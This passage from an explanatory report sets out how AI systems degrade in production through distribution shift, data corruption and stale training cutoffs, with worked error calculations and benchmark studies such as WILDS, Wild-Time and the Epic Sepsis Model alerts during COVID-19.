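# Distribution shift, data corruption and recency spikes as causes of degraded AI behaviour in production

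## How an AI system can get worse without being changed

Degradation is a fall in the quality of an AI system's outputs, measured against a fixed reference. It often follows a change to the system, such as a new model version or a faulty update. It can also happen when the system is unchanged but the data or questions reaching it are different. For example, fraudsters may adopt a method that a bank's fraud detector was not trained on, a table that feeds a sales forecast may stop updating, or thousands of people may ask a chatbot about an earthquake within an hour of it happening.

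O'Reilly's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a chapter in a handbook for engineers, opens with an example from a company executive. The company had paid consultants to build a model that predicted how many of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model took six months to build and did well at launch. A year later, it kept overestimating demand for some items, which expired unsold, and underestimating demand for others, which led to lost sales. Staff corrected the figures by hand until the predictions became too bad to use. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that such a decline can appear in business figures rather than in an error message.

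### What a test score covers

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a mathematical function that learns patterns from data and then makes predictions about data it has not seen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset to work through the example of a model that predicts customer churn for a music streaming service. Churn is the loss of customers who stop paying. The service holds facts about each subscriber, such as age, country, payment method and recent listening. It also knows whether past subscribers renewed. That outcome is the label, the correct answer used to check a prediction. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the labels of past subscribers as closely as it can.

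A good match on those subscribers proves little, because a model can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and score the finished model on these. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs, or each pairing of an input with its correct answer. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why training and test examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution. A model learns correlations and has no particular way to tell causal ones from accidental ones. If the test data come from the same distribution, every correlation that held in training will hold again, so a model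 that relies on an accidental one still scores well. The score then predicts performance on further data from that distribution. Once the system is in use, the accidental correlation may weaken or vanish, and the test score gives no indication that this will happen.

A model's overall accuracy can also fall when the mix of cases changes, even if its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose the churn model is correct for 95% of long-standing subscribers and 70% of new ones. If 10% of the subscribers in the test set are new, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If a promotion then raises the share of new subscribers to 50%, its accuracy falls to 82.5%.

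In symbols, let P be the distribution behind the training and test data, and Q the distribution in use. Let R_P be the model's average error on examples from P, and R_Q its average error on examples from Q. Then

R_Q = R_P + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the move from P to Q adds. In the invented case R_P is 7.5%, Δ is 10 percentage points and R_Q is 17.5%. The test estimates R_P and leaves Δ open. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the shared distribution as a contract that deployment often breaks. It adds that no theory can promise a small Δ for every possible Q. Any such promise needs an assumption about how P and Q are related, and somebody has to test that assumption, argue for it or enforce it when collecting the data.

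A broken contract does not always do damage. Sculley and colleagues think the condition is untenable for chatbots, but they grant that older kinds of system have often violated it in practice "with only modest harm". A change in the data is a reason to doubt the test score, but it does not prove that the answers have become worse.

### The software that feeds the model

The churn model receives a row of numbers put together by other software, called the data pipeline. In the streaming case, the pipeline looks up each subscriber in a table of profiles, adds up listening events into daily snapshots, and turns payment codes into payment types. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, distinguishes the model from the whole system, which also includes the pipeline, the servers, the application that uses the predictions,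 and the people who run it. The model is commonly a small part of this system, and much of the operational risk lies elsewhere. An error in the pipeline can pass unnoticed into a model that has nothing wrong with it.

To find out whether anything has changed, engineers need to compare two sets of data. Leest and colleagues call the first a reference batch. It contains labelled data, either held out earlier for testing or taken from a past period of acceptable performance, so the model's score on it is known. The second, an evaluation batch, contains recent data from actual use, typically a day's or a week's worth, and its labels have usually not arrived yet. For the streaming service, a reference batch might contain last spring's subscribers and their outcomes. An evaluation batch would contain the subscribers the model scored this week, whose outcomes are not yet known.

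### Chatbots, cutoffs and search

Chatbots fit this scheme less neatly. The large language model behind a chatbot learns from vast amounts of text. Sculley and colleagues point out that its possible inputs and outputs are almost unlimited, that many questions have no single correct answer, and that each reply becomes part of the input for the next. They doubt that it even makes sense to test whether two distributions over all possible texts are the same. But chatbots are exposed to the same basic problem as the churn predictor, because people use them after the period their training data covers.

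A model's training data contain nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specification page gives that model a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026, so its training data were already more than four months out of date at release. Anthropic has since moved the model to legacy status, but newer models have the same kind of gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, so by early December that model's training data were seven months out of date.

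A model's training cutoff stays fixed while the world changes, which makes its answers worse in two ways. First, a growing share of questions concerns events that the model has never read about. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that its models may lack accurate information on such events. Second, the correct answers to some old questions change. For example, the same reply about who holds an office can be right at the model's release and wrong once someone else is elected.

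The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, for example by searching the web, and the model uses them to write its answer. This can close the gap, but it also adds a stage that can fail. The search may find nothing or return the wrong pages, or the model may misuse good ones. Naveed and colleagues therefore want engineers to assess retrieval and writing separately. With retrieval, the system's input also includes web pages that its operator neither writes nor controls, and those pages can change overnight.

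### Why nobody may notice

In an outage, a system stops answering or answers too slowly. Pages fail to load, errors jump and customers complain, and engineers have long had tools to detect this. In degradation, the content of the answers gets worse, which can happen while the service runs normally. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction between "operational" monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure gives consistent service, and "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended.

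An AI system can get worse without being changed because a model returns a well-formed answer to almost any well-formed input. Suppose a fault in the pipeline records a frequent listener as having played nothing all month. The churn model accepts the zero as a valid input and returns a valid but high probability that this person will leave, and no component crashes. Similarly, a chatbot that describes a government since voted out of office still writes fluently. In the 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues call such cases silent failures, in which the system stays available and its responses stay technically valid while their quality falls.

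Labels would reveal the fall in performance, but they arrive late. The churn model in Leest and colleagues' case scores each subscription seven days before it expires, and a subscriber counts as lost after failing to renew within 30 days of expiry. The labels therefore arrive 37 days after the prediction. If the pipeline breaks on March 1, the first labels that could reveal it arrive on April 7, and by then the service has acted on more than five weeks of bad scores. Labels take longer in other fields. A lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed charge, and a fraud that nobody detects is never labelled as fraud.

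Chatbot answers often have no correctness label to begin with, because someone who knows the truth would have to read them. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on named the lack of high-quality reference answers as a barrier to monitoring. Without reference answers, an evaluator often can't reliably tell whether an output is correct.

Chance also makes degradation harder to detect. Generative systems typically vary their output, so the same question can get a good answer and then a poor one five minutes later. One bad answer is therefore no evidence of degradation. The evidence is a fall in the average over many answers, on the same measure, against a fixed baseline. A company that compares each week only with the week before could lose half a percentage point a week and never see an alarming drop, though after twenty weeks it would be ten points down. Many operators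 seem to have no fixed baseline. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines, and thresholds for acting on departures from them, among the gaps in current practice.

### Causes outside the system and inside it

This report covers three external causes of degradation, meaning changes in what reaches the system. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data that developers built or tested a system on and the distribution it receives in use. The difference can be in the mix of inputs, in how common each answer is, or in which answer is correct for a given input. Data corruption means that a recorded input no longer matches the fact or message it was meant to record. A recency spike is a sudden, short-lived surge of requests about something that has just happened. "Recency spike" is a working name, not an established term.

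Distribution shift, data corruption and recency spikes overlap. A surge of questions about an earthquake also changes the mix of inputs, and a pipeline that records false zeros changes the distribution of the data even when users behave as before. Some writers use "drift" for any change in a model's inputs, whatever the cause. Telling the causes apart matters when choosing a fix, because a model retrained on false zeros would learn the errors.

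Internal causes are changes that the operator makes to the model or to the software around it, such as replacing the model behind a chatbot. To a user, the result can look the same as that of an external cause. Internal and external causes are also hard to separate in the data pipeline, which often belongs to the same company as the model. If one team edits a table and garbles the input to another team's model, the company has changed its own software, but the model is unchanged and receives corrupted data. For the people responsible for that model, the cause is external.

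The damage discussed here is accidental. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, a deliberate attack, from noise by how the damage occurs. In poisoning, an adversary with a limited budget chooses which examples to add or alter, mostly in data collected for training. Noise arises while the data are being generated, and the examples open to tampering are determined by chance.

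The data alone may not show whether a change was accidental or deliberate. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that poisoned training data are hard to tell from a corpus that is merely noisy. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, says that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. But innocent changes can also be abrupt. The guidance itself lists a pipeline that switches a measurement from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and breaking news can change the data just as suddenly. A sudden change is therefore a reason to investigate but poor evidence of an attack. Records of who altered which data and when are better evidence, and the agencies recommend keeping them in a signed,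 append-only log.

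## Distribution shift and how it raises error

Researchers classify distribution shifts by asking which part of the data has changed and which part has stayed the same. Let X be the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and Y the correct answer, such as whether the patient has a disease. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each pairing occurs, and it splits into a product in two ways:

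P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X) is how often each answer is correct among cases with a given input. P(Y) is how often each answer is correct overall, and P(X|Y) is how often each input occurs among cases with a given answer. The definitions follow from this:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same.
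- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives a medical example of each kind of shift. Covariate shift occurs when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones, in whom the same findings still point to the same disease. Label shift occurs when an outbreak makes a rare disease common. Concept drift occurs when new clinical guidelines change the diagnosis that goes with the same findings.

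Authors define concept drift differently. The formula in that review also requires P(X) to stay fixed, although according to its text P(X) may also change in practice. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution that affects a model's predictions. Here it means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

### An outbreak that fits two definitions

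Suppose that 80% of people with a disease have a fever, and so do 20% of people without it. Before an outbreak, 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease. Of every 1,000 patients, 80 have the disease and a fever, and 180 have a fever without the disease, so a patient with a fever has a 31% chance of having the disease. During the outbreak, 40% of patients have the disease. The two groups now number 320 and 120, and the chance rises to 73%.

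The disease causes fever as often as before, so this is label shift. But the probability that a feverish patient has the disease, P(Y|X), has risen from 31% to 73%, so it is also concept drift. The share of patients with a fever has also risen, from 26% to 44%, so someone who looked only at the inputs could mistake this for covariate shift.

Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. In an app that sorts photos of cats and dogs, each photo has one right answer. If more dog owners join and their dogs look like the earlier dogs, P(X) and P(Y) both change, while P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) stay the same.

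Because the types of shift overlap, identifying what has stayed constant is more useful than naming the type. In the outbreak, the disease's symptoms have not changed, so the clinic can keep the fever rates, put in the new share of ill patients and calculate 73%. If the disease had mutated and stopped causing fever, that correction would make the estimate worse.

A model can also get worse on one measure and not on another, as the outbreak shows. A model trained beforehand still correctly gives feverish patients a higher risk than the rest, but its probabilities are far too low. Its ranking holds up while its calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, decays. Guan, Bates and Zhou describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury with the same result, which a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed. Calibration decayed because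 both the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors had changed.

### Splitting a rise in average error

Average error can rise because hard cases become more common, as with the churn model's new subscribers, or because the model does worse on cases of the same kind. A short piece of algebra separates the two. Divide the inputs into groups. Let w be a group's share of the inputs in the old period and e the model's error on it, and let w′ and e′ be the same quantities in the new period. The change in average error is

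Σ w′e′ − Σ we.

Adding and subtracting Σ w′e gives

Σ (w′ − w) e + Σ w′ (e′ − e).

The sum on the left is the mix effect, which holds each group's error at its old value and changes only the shares. The sum on the right is the within-group effect, which weights each group's change in error by its new share.

For example, a model might have an error rate of 5% on an easy group of inputs and 20% on a hard group. If the easy group makes up 80% of inputs, average error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If the split moves to 50/50 and nothing else changes, average error rises to 12.5%, and the entire increase of 4.5 percentage points is a mix effect. If error on the hard group also rises from 20% to 26%, that adds a within-group effect of 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, and average error reaches 15.5%.

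The split depends partly on convention. Weighting each group's change in error by its old share is equally valid, and would give 1.2 points within groups and 6.3 points from the mix. The total is 7.5 points either way, but two analysts who report "the mix effect" may have calculated different quantities.

The effects can also cancel out. Suppose the easy group grows from 80% to 95% of inputs while the error on the hard group doubles to 40%. Average error falls from 8% to 6.75%, so a dashboard that tracks only the average shows an improvement. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that averages can mask a decline in particular groups of patients in this way.

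The split between mix and within-group effects also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If error rises among new subscribers to a streaming service, the reason may be that more of them are now students, whose behaviour was always hard to predict. Making students a separate group turns this within-group effect into a mix effect. In the extreme case, every distinct input is its own group. An unchanged model gives the same output for the same input, so its average error on that input can change only if the correct answers change. With groups this fine, changes in P(X) cause the mix effect and changes in P(Y|X) cause the within-group effect.

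### Predicting the new error from old labels

If only the mix has changed, an operator can work out the new error without any new labels. As before, P is the old distribution, Q the new one and R_Q the average error on Q. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average error on inputs of type x. Then

R_Q = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the old data in which each example counts Q(x)/P(x) times, a method called importance weighting. In the example above, the easy group's share fell from 80% to 50%, so its weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The hard group's weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Suppose the old test set has 1,000 labelled examples, 800 easy and 200 hard, with 40 mistakes in each group. The unweighted error rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. Weighting the mistakes raises it to (40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5)/1,000 = 12.5%, which matches the direct calculation.

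The method assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that every type of input in the new data also occurs in the old data. If the error on the hard group has risen to 26%, the true overall error is 15.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 12.5%. If a tenth of the new inputs belong to a type that was absent before, their weight is 0.1 divided by zero, and the old data contain no evidence about them. Because the weights here apply to whole groups, the make-up of each group must also have stayed the same.

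Dolin and colleagues point out that operators typically can't verify that P(Y|X) is unchanged without explicitly testing for it, and such a test needs the recent labels the operator lacks. The requirement about input types is easier to check but is often only barely met. Suppose a group made up 1% of those 1,000 test examples and is now half of all inputs. Each of its ten examples then counts 50 times, so one more or one fewer mistake among them changes the estimate by five percentage points.

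The same calculation works for label shift, with answers in place of inputs. In the outbreak, each ill patient in the old data would count 0.4/0.1 = 4 times and each healthy one 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 times. This requires P(X|Y) to be unchanged, and the operator needs some way to learn how common the disease has become.

### Why error rises within a group

One reason distribution shift raises error is that cases that were rare in training can become common. A model fits such cases poorly because it has seen few examples, but this has little effect on its average error while they remain rare. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a model that flags toxic online comments, grouping the comments by the demographics they mention. The model was right on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in the worst-performing group, which was a minority in the training data. A training method that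 gave more weight to whichever group was performing worst raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, which suggests that rarity was part of the problem but not all of it.

Varied training data also helps with unfamiliar cases. The same researchers trained one model to predict star ratings using only book reviews, and another using the same number of reviews from four product categories. The second model was modestly better on most categories that neither had been trained on. On garden products, for example, it scored 79.7%, compared with 75.5% for the books-only model.

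Error also rises when a model relies on an association that no longer holds. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the titles of scientific papers. The phrase "neural network attack" used to indicate a computer security paper, but later became more common in machine learning. A classifier that learned the old association misclassifies new machine learning papers as computer security.

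Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how distribution shift affects accuracy using 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained models to tell male from female portraits using all pictures up to a cutoff year, then tested them on later years. Convolutional networks, which recognise images by combining small local patterns, reached 92.8% accuracy on the training period and lost almost 14 points on later years. A small network without this structure reached only 69.3% but lost 7.1 points. The researchers conclude that the most informative cues in any period, such as details of hair and clothing, are also the most specific to that period and the first to stop being reliable.

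They did not isolate the cues, and they acknowledge that larger models tended to decay more than small ones of the same type, so size may explain part of the pattern. The convolutional networks decayed faster but were still much more accurate on later years than the plain network, at about 79% versus 62%. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, a task on which every model did about equally well at first, most models lost about 3 points.

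### Tests that split the data by time

A standard test set mixes old and recent examples at random. A time-split benchmark instead trains on everything before some date and tests on what came after, which is closer to how people use models. Yao and colleagues assembled five datasets of this kind with six tasks. For the yearbook portraits, they trained on pictures from before 1970 and tested on later ones. These are the results for ordinary training:

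| Task | Score in the training period (%) | Score in the later period (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the person in a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

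The scores are accuracies, except for death in hospital, where the score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and 50 is chance. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the gaps in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score, so the lower percentage is safer to quote for ordinary training. None of the methods the researchers tried for coping with shift was consistently better than ordinary training.

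WILDS is the older and broader collection, with ten datasets in which the training and test data differ by place, source or population as well as time. A tumour-detection model scored 93.2% on tissue slides from the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. A code-completion model's score fell from 75.4% on familiar projects to 67.9% on unfamiliar ones.

Neither benchmark can show how often shift does harm, because both research groups acknowledge selecting datasets with large drops in performance. That was sensible for testing new training methods, which need room for improvement, but it means the averages describe cases where shift was already known to do harm.

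These gaps may also exist partly because later data is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs. Where farmers plant wheat more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on photographs of those fields would make more mistakes. The fair comparison is therefore between the old model and one trained on the new data, with both tested on the new data, rather than between the old model's scores on old and new data. Where Koh and colleagues had enough data, they trained models on a mixture of old and new examples and tested them on new ones, and large gaps remained between these models and the old ones.

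Iovine and colleagues made a similar comparison year by year for the yearbook portraits and got a milder result. For the period around 1970, one of their models scored about 99% on portraits from that period and 77% on those from later years. That 77% was roughly 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later years, so the retrained models would have scored about 86%. By this estimate, some 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder pictures and only 9 from the model's age. The exact split is doubtful, because the dataset has only about 400 portraits a year, and a model retrained on so few may score lower than is possible. Yao and colleagues, who trained on both periods together, attributed the drop to the shift. Still, retraining can recover only the part of a loss that comes from the model's age.

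### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

The best-known hospital case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score exceeds a threshold. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, aligning the counts by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

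From three weeks before that week to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

This is strong evidence that the inputs changed, but it does not measure error. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, which they list as a limitation. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so healthier patients stayed away and the remaining ones were sicker on average. The absence of healthier patients can't account for all the alerts, because even if none of them would have set one off, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients is only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from a change in which patients were in hospital. Some or most of those alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first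 wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

The alert counts in this case show a burden on staff, which can justify switching off even accurate alerts. Later papers tend to treat the case as one of a failing model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, for instance, cites it as an example of drift and suggests that the algorithm may have become less reliable. That may be true, but the alert counts don't establish it.

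### What the 91% figure counts

The widely circulated claim that "91% of models degrade" over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports degradation in 91% of 128 cases, each combining one of four model types (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with one of 32 datasets. The datasets covered weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks.

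For each combination, the researchers simulated thousands of deployments. They picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, tested the model some random number of days later, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. They then plotted this ratio against the model's age. Averaging over many starting dates separates the effect of a model's age from the effects of events in any particular year.

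The 91% is still a poor basis for a general claim. The paper doesn't state how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. The cases also overlap heavily, since 15 airports and 11 stocks make up most of the datasets. All the tasks were numerical forecasts, with no images or text, and none of the models was in use. The figure does support the narrower claim that simple forecasting models trained on one year of data usually get less accurate by some amount as they age.

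In tests by Vela and colleagues, a linear model stayed accurate throughout on one dataset, while a neural network trained on the same data did well for about a year and then failed abruptly. The same change in the data can therefore make one model fail and barely affect another. For a fixed model, expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so it stays the same if that distribution does. Vela and colleagues go too far when they take this result as a sign that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data does not fully explain, and that the true causes lie in the models. They had screened their data for abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but its relation to the inputs can change even when the quantity itself varies smoothly.

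### Newer evidence from hospitals and language models

Recent studies of clinical predictors mostly find slow and moderate decline. Guan, Bates and Zhou summarise a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which four models that predicted deaths remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually became less effective. They also describe a study of cardiac surgery in the UK between 2012 and 2019 that found strong evidence of decline in models for surgical risk. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a test in live use of a model that predicted death after surgery. The mix of patients differed because only the original data included outpatients. The model's ability to rank patients by risk fell by a statistically significant but modest amount and remained high.

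These results suggest that the large benchmark gaps are at the upper end of a range. They don't rule out worse cases, since hospitals are more likely to publish on models they have kept in use.

Newer studies of language models have found that accuracy declines gradually from before the knowledge cutoff, rather than staying level until that date and then dropping. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested a range of models on over 31,000 questions generated from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. Over those five years, accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple choice. The decline was smooth and began before the models' cutoffs. Giving the models recent news articles raised their scores, but the downward trend remained.

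In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied concept drift by collecting successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisations. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where the recommendation had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Across the models, accuracy was lower the more recent the guideline was, and it fell roughly in a straight line, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs.

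The researchers attribute this to recent guidelines appearing less often in the training text than older ones, which other authors have had years to cite. On this account, the last months before the cutoff are another case of sparse training data. The explanation is plausible but untested, and guidelines from different years may also differ in difficulty. Search tools did not reliably fix the problem, with effects ranging from a 3% loss to a 14% gain. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5, so the measured levels are out of date, but newer models are still subject to the lag between an event and the text written about it.

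*LLMLagBench* (2025) tests where a model's knowledge ends by asking about dated events. It found several partial cutoffs within a single model, and differences of months to years between the cutoffs it detected and those that providers declare. An operator who relies on the declared date may therefore overestimate what a model knows about the year before it.

It is unclear whether better models decline more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites results from the FreshBench benchmark in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. That would fit what Holzinger and Colletti found for image models. But Dai and colleagues criticise FreshBench for having few questions and uneven coverage over time, which make trends hard to read.

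### From changed inputs to worse answers

A change in a model's inputs shows that the model has got worse only if several other premises hold, and people tend to leave these out.

First, the distribution must have changed. Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little by chance, and statistical tests are designed to distinguish these differences from a real shift. This premise is often the easiest to establish.

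A change in the mix of groups changes average error only if the model's error differs between groups. If the error is the same in every group, the mix effect Σ (w′ − w) e equals e times the sum of the changes in share, which is always zero. The mix can then go from 80/20 to 20/80 without changing average error. Koh and colleagues found a real shift that did not raise error, in pictures from car cameras. They trained a model to report which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in a picture. About half of the training pictures showed daytime scenes, but the test pictures were all taken at other times, mostly in the dark. Although the shift is easy to see in the pictures, accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 87.1% on a mixture like the training data.

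Other researchers had found that darkness does hurt models that draw a box around each object or trace its outline. Koh and colleagues suggest that it is easier to notice a car's tail lights at night than to locate its edges. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the task and the model.

Whether a model has become worse depends on whether it is compared with its own past performance or with a model trained on newer data. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of business data split by time, includes datasets on which error fell as the data moved further from the training period, apparently because the outcomes had become less noisy. A model trained on the newer data would have had even lower error. The advantage of newer training data can be small. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It scored 76.0%, and a model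 trained on the later years was never more than 1.1 points better.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) distinguish deteriorating from non-deteriorating shifts and argue that only deteriorating shifts should trigger an alarm.

Unchanged inputs don't guarantee unchanged accuracy either. If a revised guideline changes the correct treatment for one patient in ten, a model that follows the old guideline will be wrong about all of those patients, even though a comparison of this month's patients with last year's shows no difference.

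## Data corruption and how it reaches the output

Data corruption means that the records themselves are wrong, whereas a distribution can shift while every record stays accurate. Leest and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics between a true value, as it occurs in the population, and the value that a system records. Here, X is the true input and X\* is the recorded one. In a churn model, for example, X could be a subscriber's real listening time last month, and X\* the number in the table that feeds the model. The model's output depends on X\*, even though the subscriber's decision to leave depends on X.

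The two can differ in several ways:

- Random noise: X\* differs from X by an amount that varies unpredictably, as when a finger slips on a keyboard.
- Systematic error: X\* differs from X in the same way every time, as with a scale that reads 2 kg too high.
- Missing value: the table has no value, or has a default such as zero in its place.
- Stale value: X\* was correct once but is out of date.
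- Inconsistent values: two recorded values can't both be true, as when an account's first payment comes before its creation.

Data corruption that stays constant does not necessarily degrade a model's performance. If a hospital's scale read 2 kg too high when the training data were collected and still does, the model learned from readings with the same error, and its test score already includes the effect. Degradation starts when a fault appears, grows or disappears after training. Repairing the scale could make the predictions worse until somebody retrains the model.

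Random noise can also do harm, even when it averages zero. Suppose a straight-line model has one input, whose true values have variance V, and recording adds independent noise with variance N. The best slope for the noisy data is the clean-data slope times V/(V + N). If N is a quarter of V, that factor is 0.8. A model trained on clean data keeps the full slope, so its predictions vary too much with input differences that are partly noise.

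### A change of unit, from source to output

A fault can travel from a source table to a confident wrong answer without setting off an error. Suppose a simplified churn model has one input, the hours a subscriber listened in the past 30 days, and calculates

log-odds of leaving = 1 − 0.1 × hours.

Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of leaving. For someone who listened for 5 hours, the log-odds are 0.5 and p is 62%, so the service offers a discount.

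The team that owns the listening table then switches from hours to minutes, perhaps because another product needs finer detail. The column keeps its name, but the pipeline now copies 300 where it used to copy 5. The value passes a type check, which tests only whether it is a number. The model calculates 1 − 0.1 × 300 = −29, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. The subscriber gets no discount and leaves.

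The answer is so confident because the formula extends the old trend to an input far outside the range of the training data. A model built from decision trees, like the one in Leest and colleagues' example, would give a less extreme answer. It sorts inputs by thresholds, so it would group 300 with the heaviest listeners and return that group's probability, perhaps 3%. That answer is just as wrong for this subscriber, but it looks more normal on a dashboard.

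### Typing errors, blur and misheard words

Some corruption occurs before any pipeline handles the data, for example when a camera lens gets dirty or a user mistypes a question. Researchers study it by deliberately damaging clean inputs, keeping the correct answers the same and measuring how far the model's score falls. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established this approach in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to a standard set of test photographs at five levels of severity.

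*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether 41 language models with publicly available weights could identify what a user wanted from a short request, without worked examples. The study corrupted 500 requests in four ways and focused on the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text. Putting everything in lower case did no measurable harm, and removing punctuation did almost none. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 percentage points on average.

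Typing errors did the most damage, and their effect varied most from model to model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest score on clean text, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model in the same series. A good score on clean text is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle typing errors. The study used only one set of random errors, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

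Tokenisation probably explains part of this pattern. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A lower-case word usually still maps to familiar tokens, but a misspelt one breaks into fragments that seldom occurred together in training.

The effect of typing errors also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), they lowered performance across all the models, including the larger ones. But at a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on mathematical word problems fell more. One plausible reason is that a sentence often contains several clues to its general meaning, whereas a word problem can depend on every quantity in it. Many of the models tested are small or old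 by current standards, so the strongest systems may lose less performance.

Speech recognition and scanning can produce errors that are harder to undo than typing errors. A typing error usually leaves a non-word, which shows the mistake and often the intended word. A speech recogniser chooses among real words, so it may turn "fifteen" into "fifty", and scanning software may lose the decimal point in "1.5 mg". The result is a well-formed sentence with a different meaning. A language model cannot recover the original unless the surrounding text conflicts with the error.

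### Faults in the data pipeline

A join combines two tables by matching a shared identifier. In Leest and colleagues' example, mismatched identifiers prevent the join from linking some subscribers to their listening events, so the pipeline fills their activity counts with zeros. The researchers simulated this by setting the activity figures to zero for a random half of the subscribers. The model's F1 score changed by 0.09 on average. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing subscribers that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

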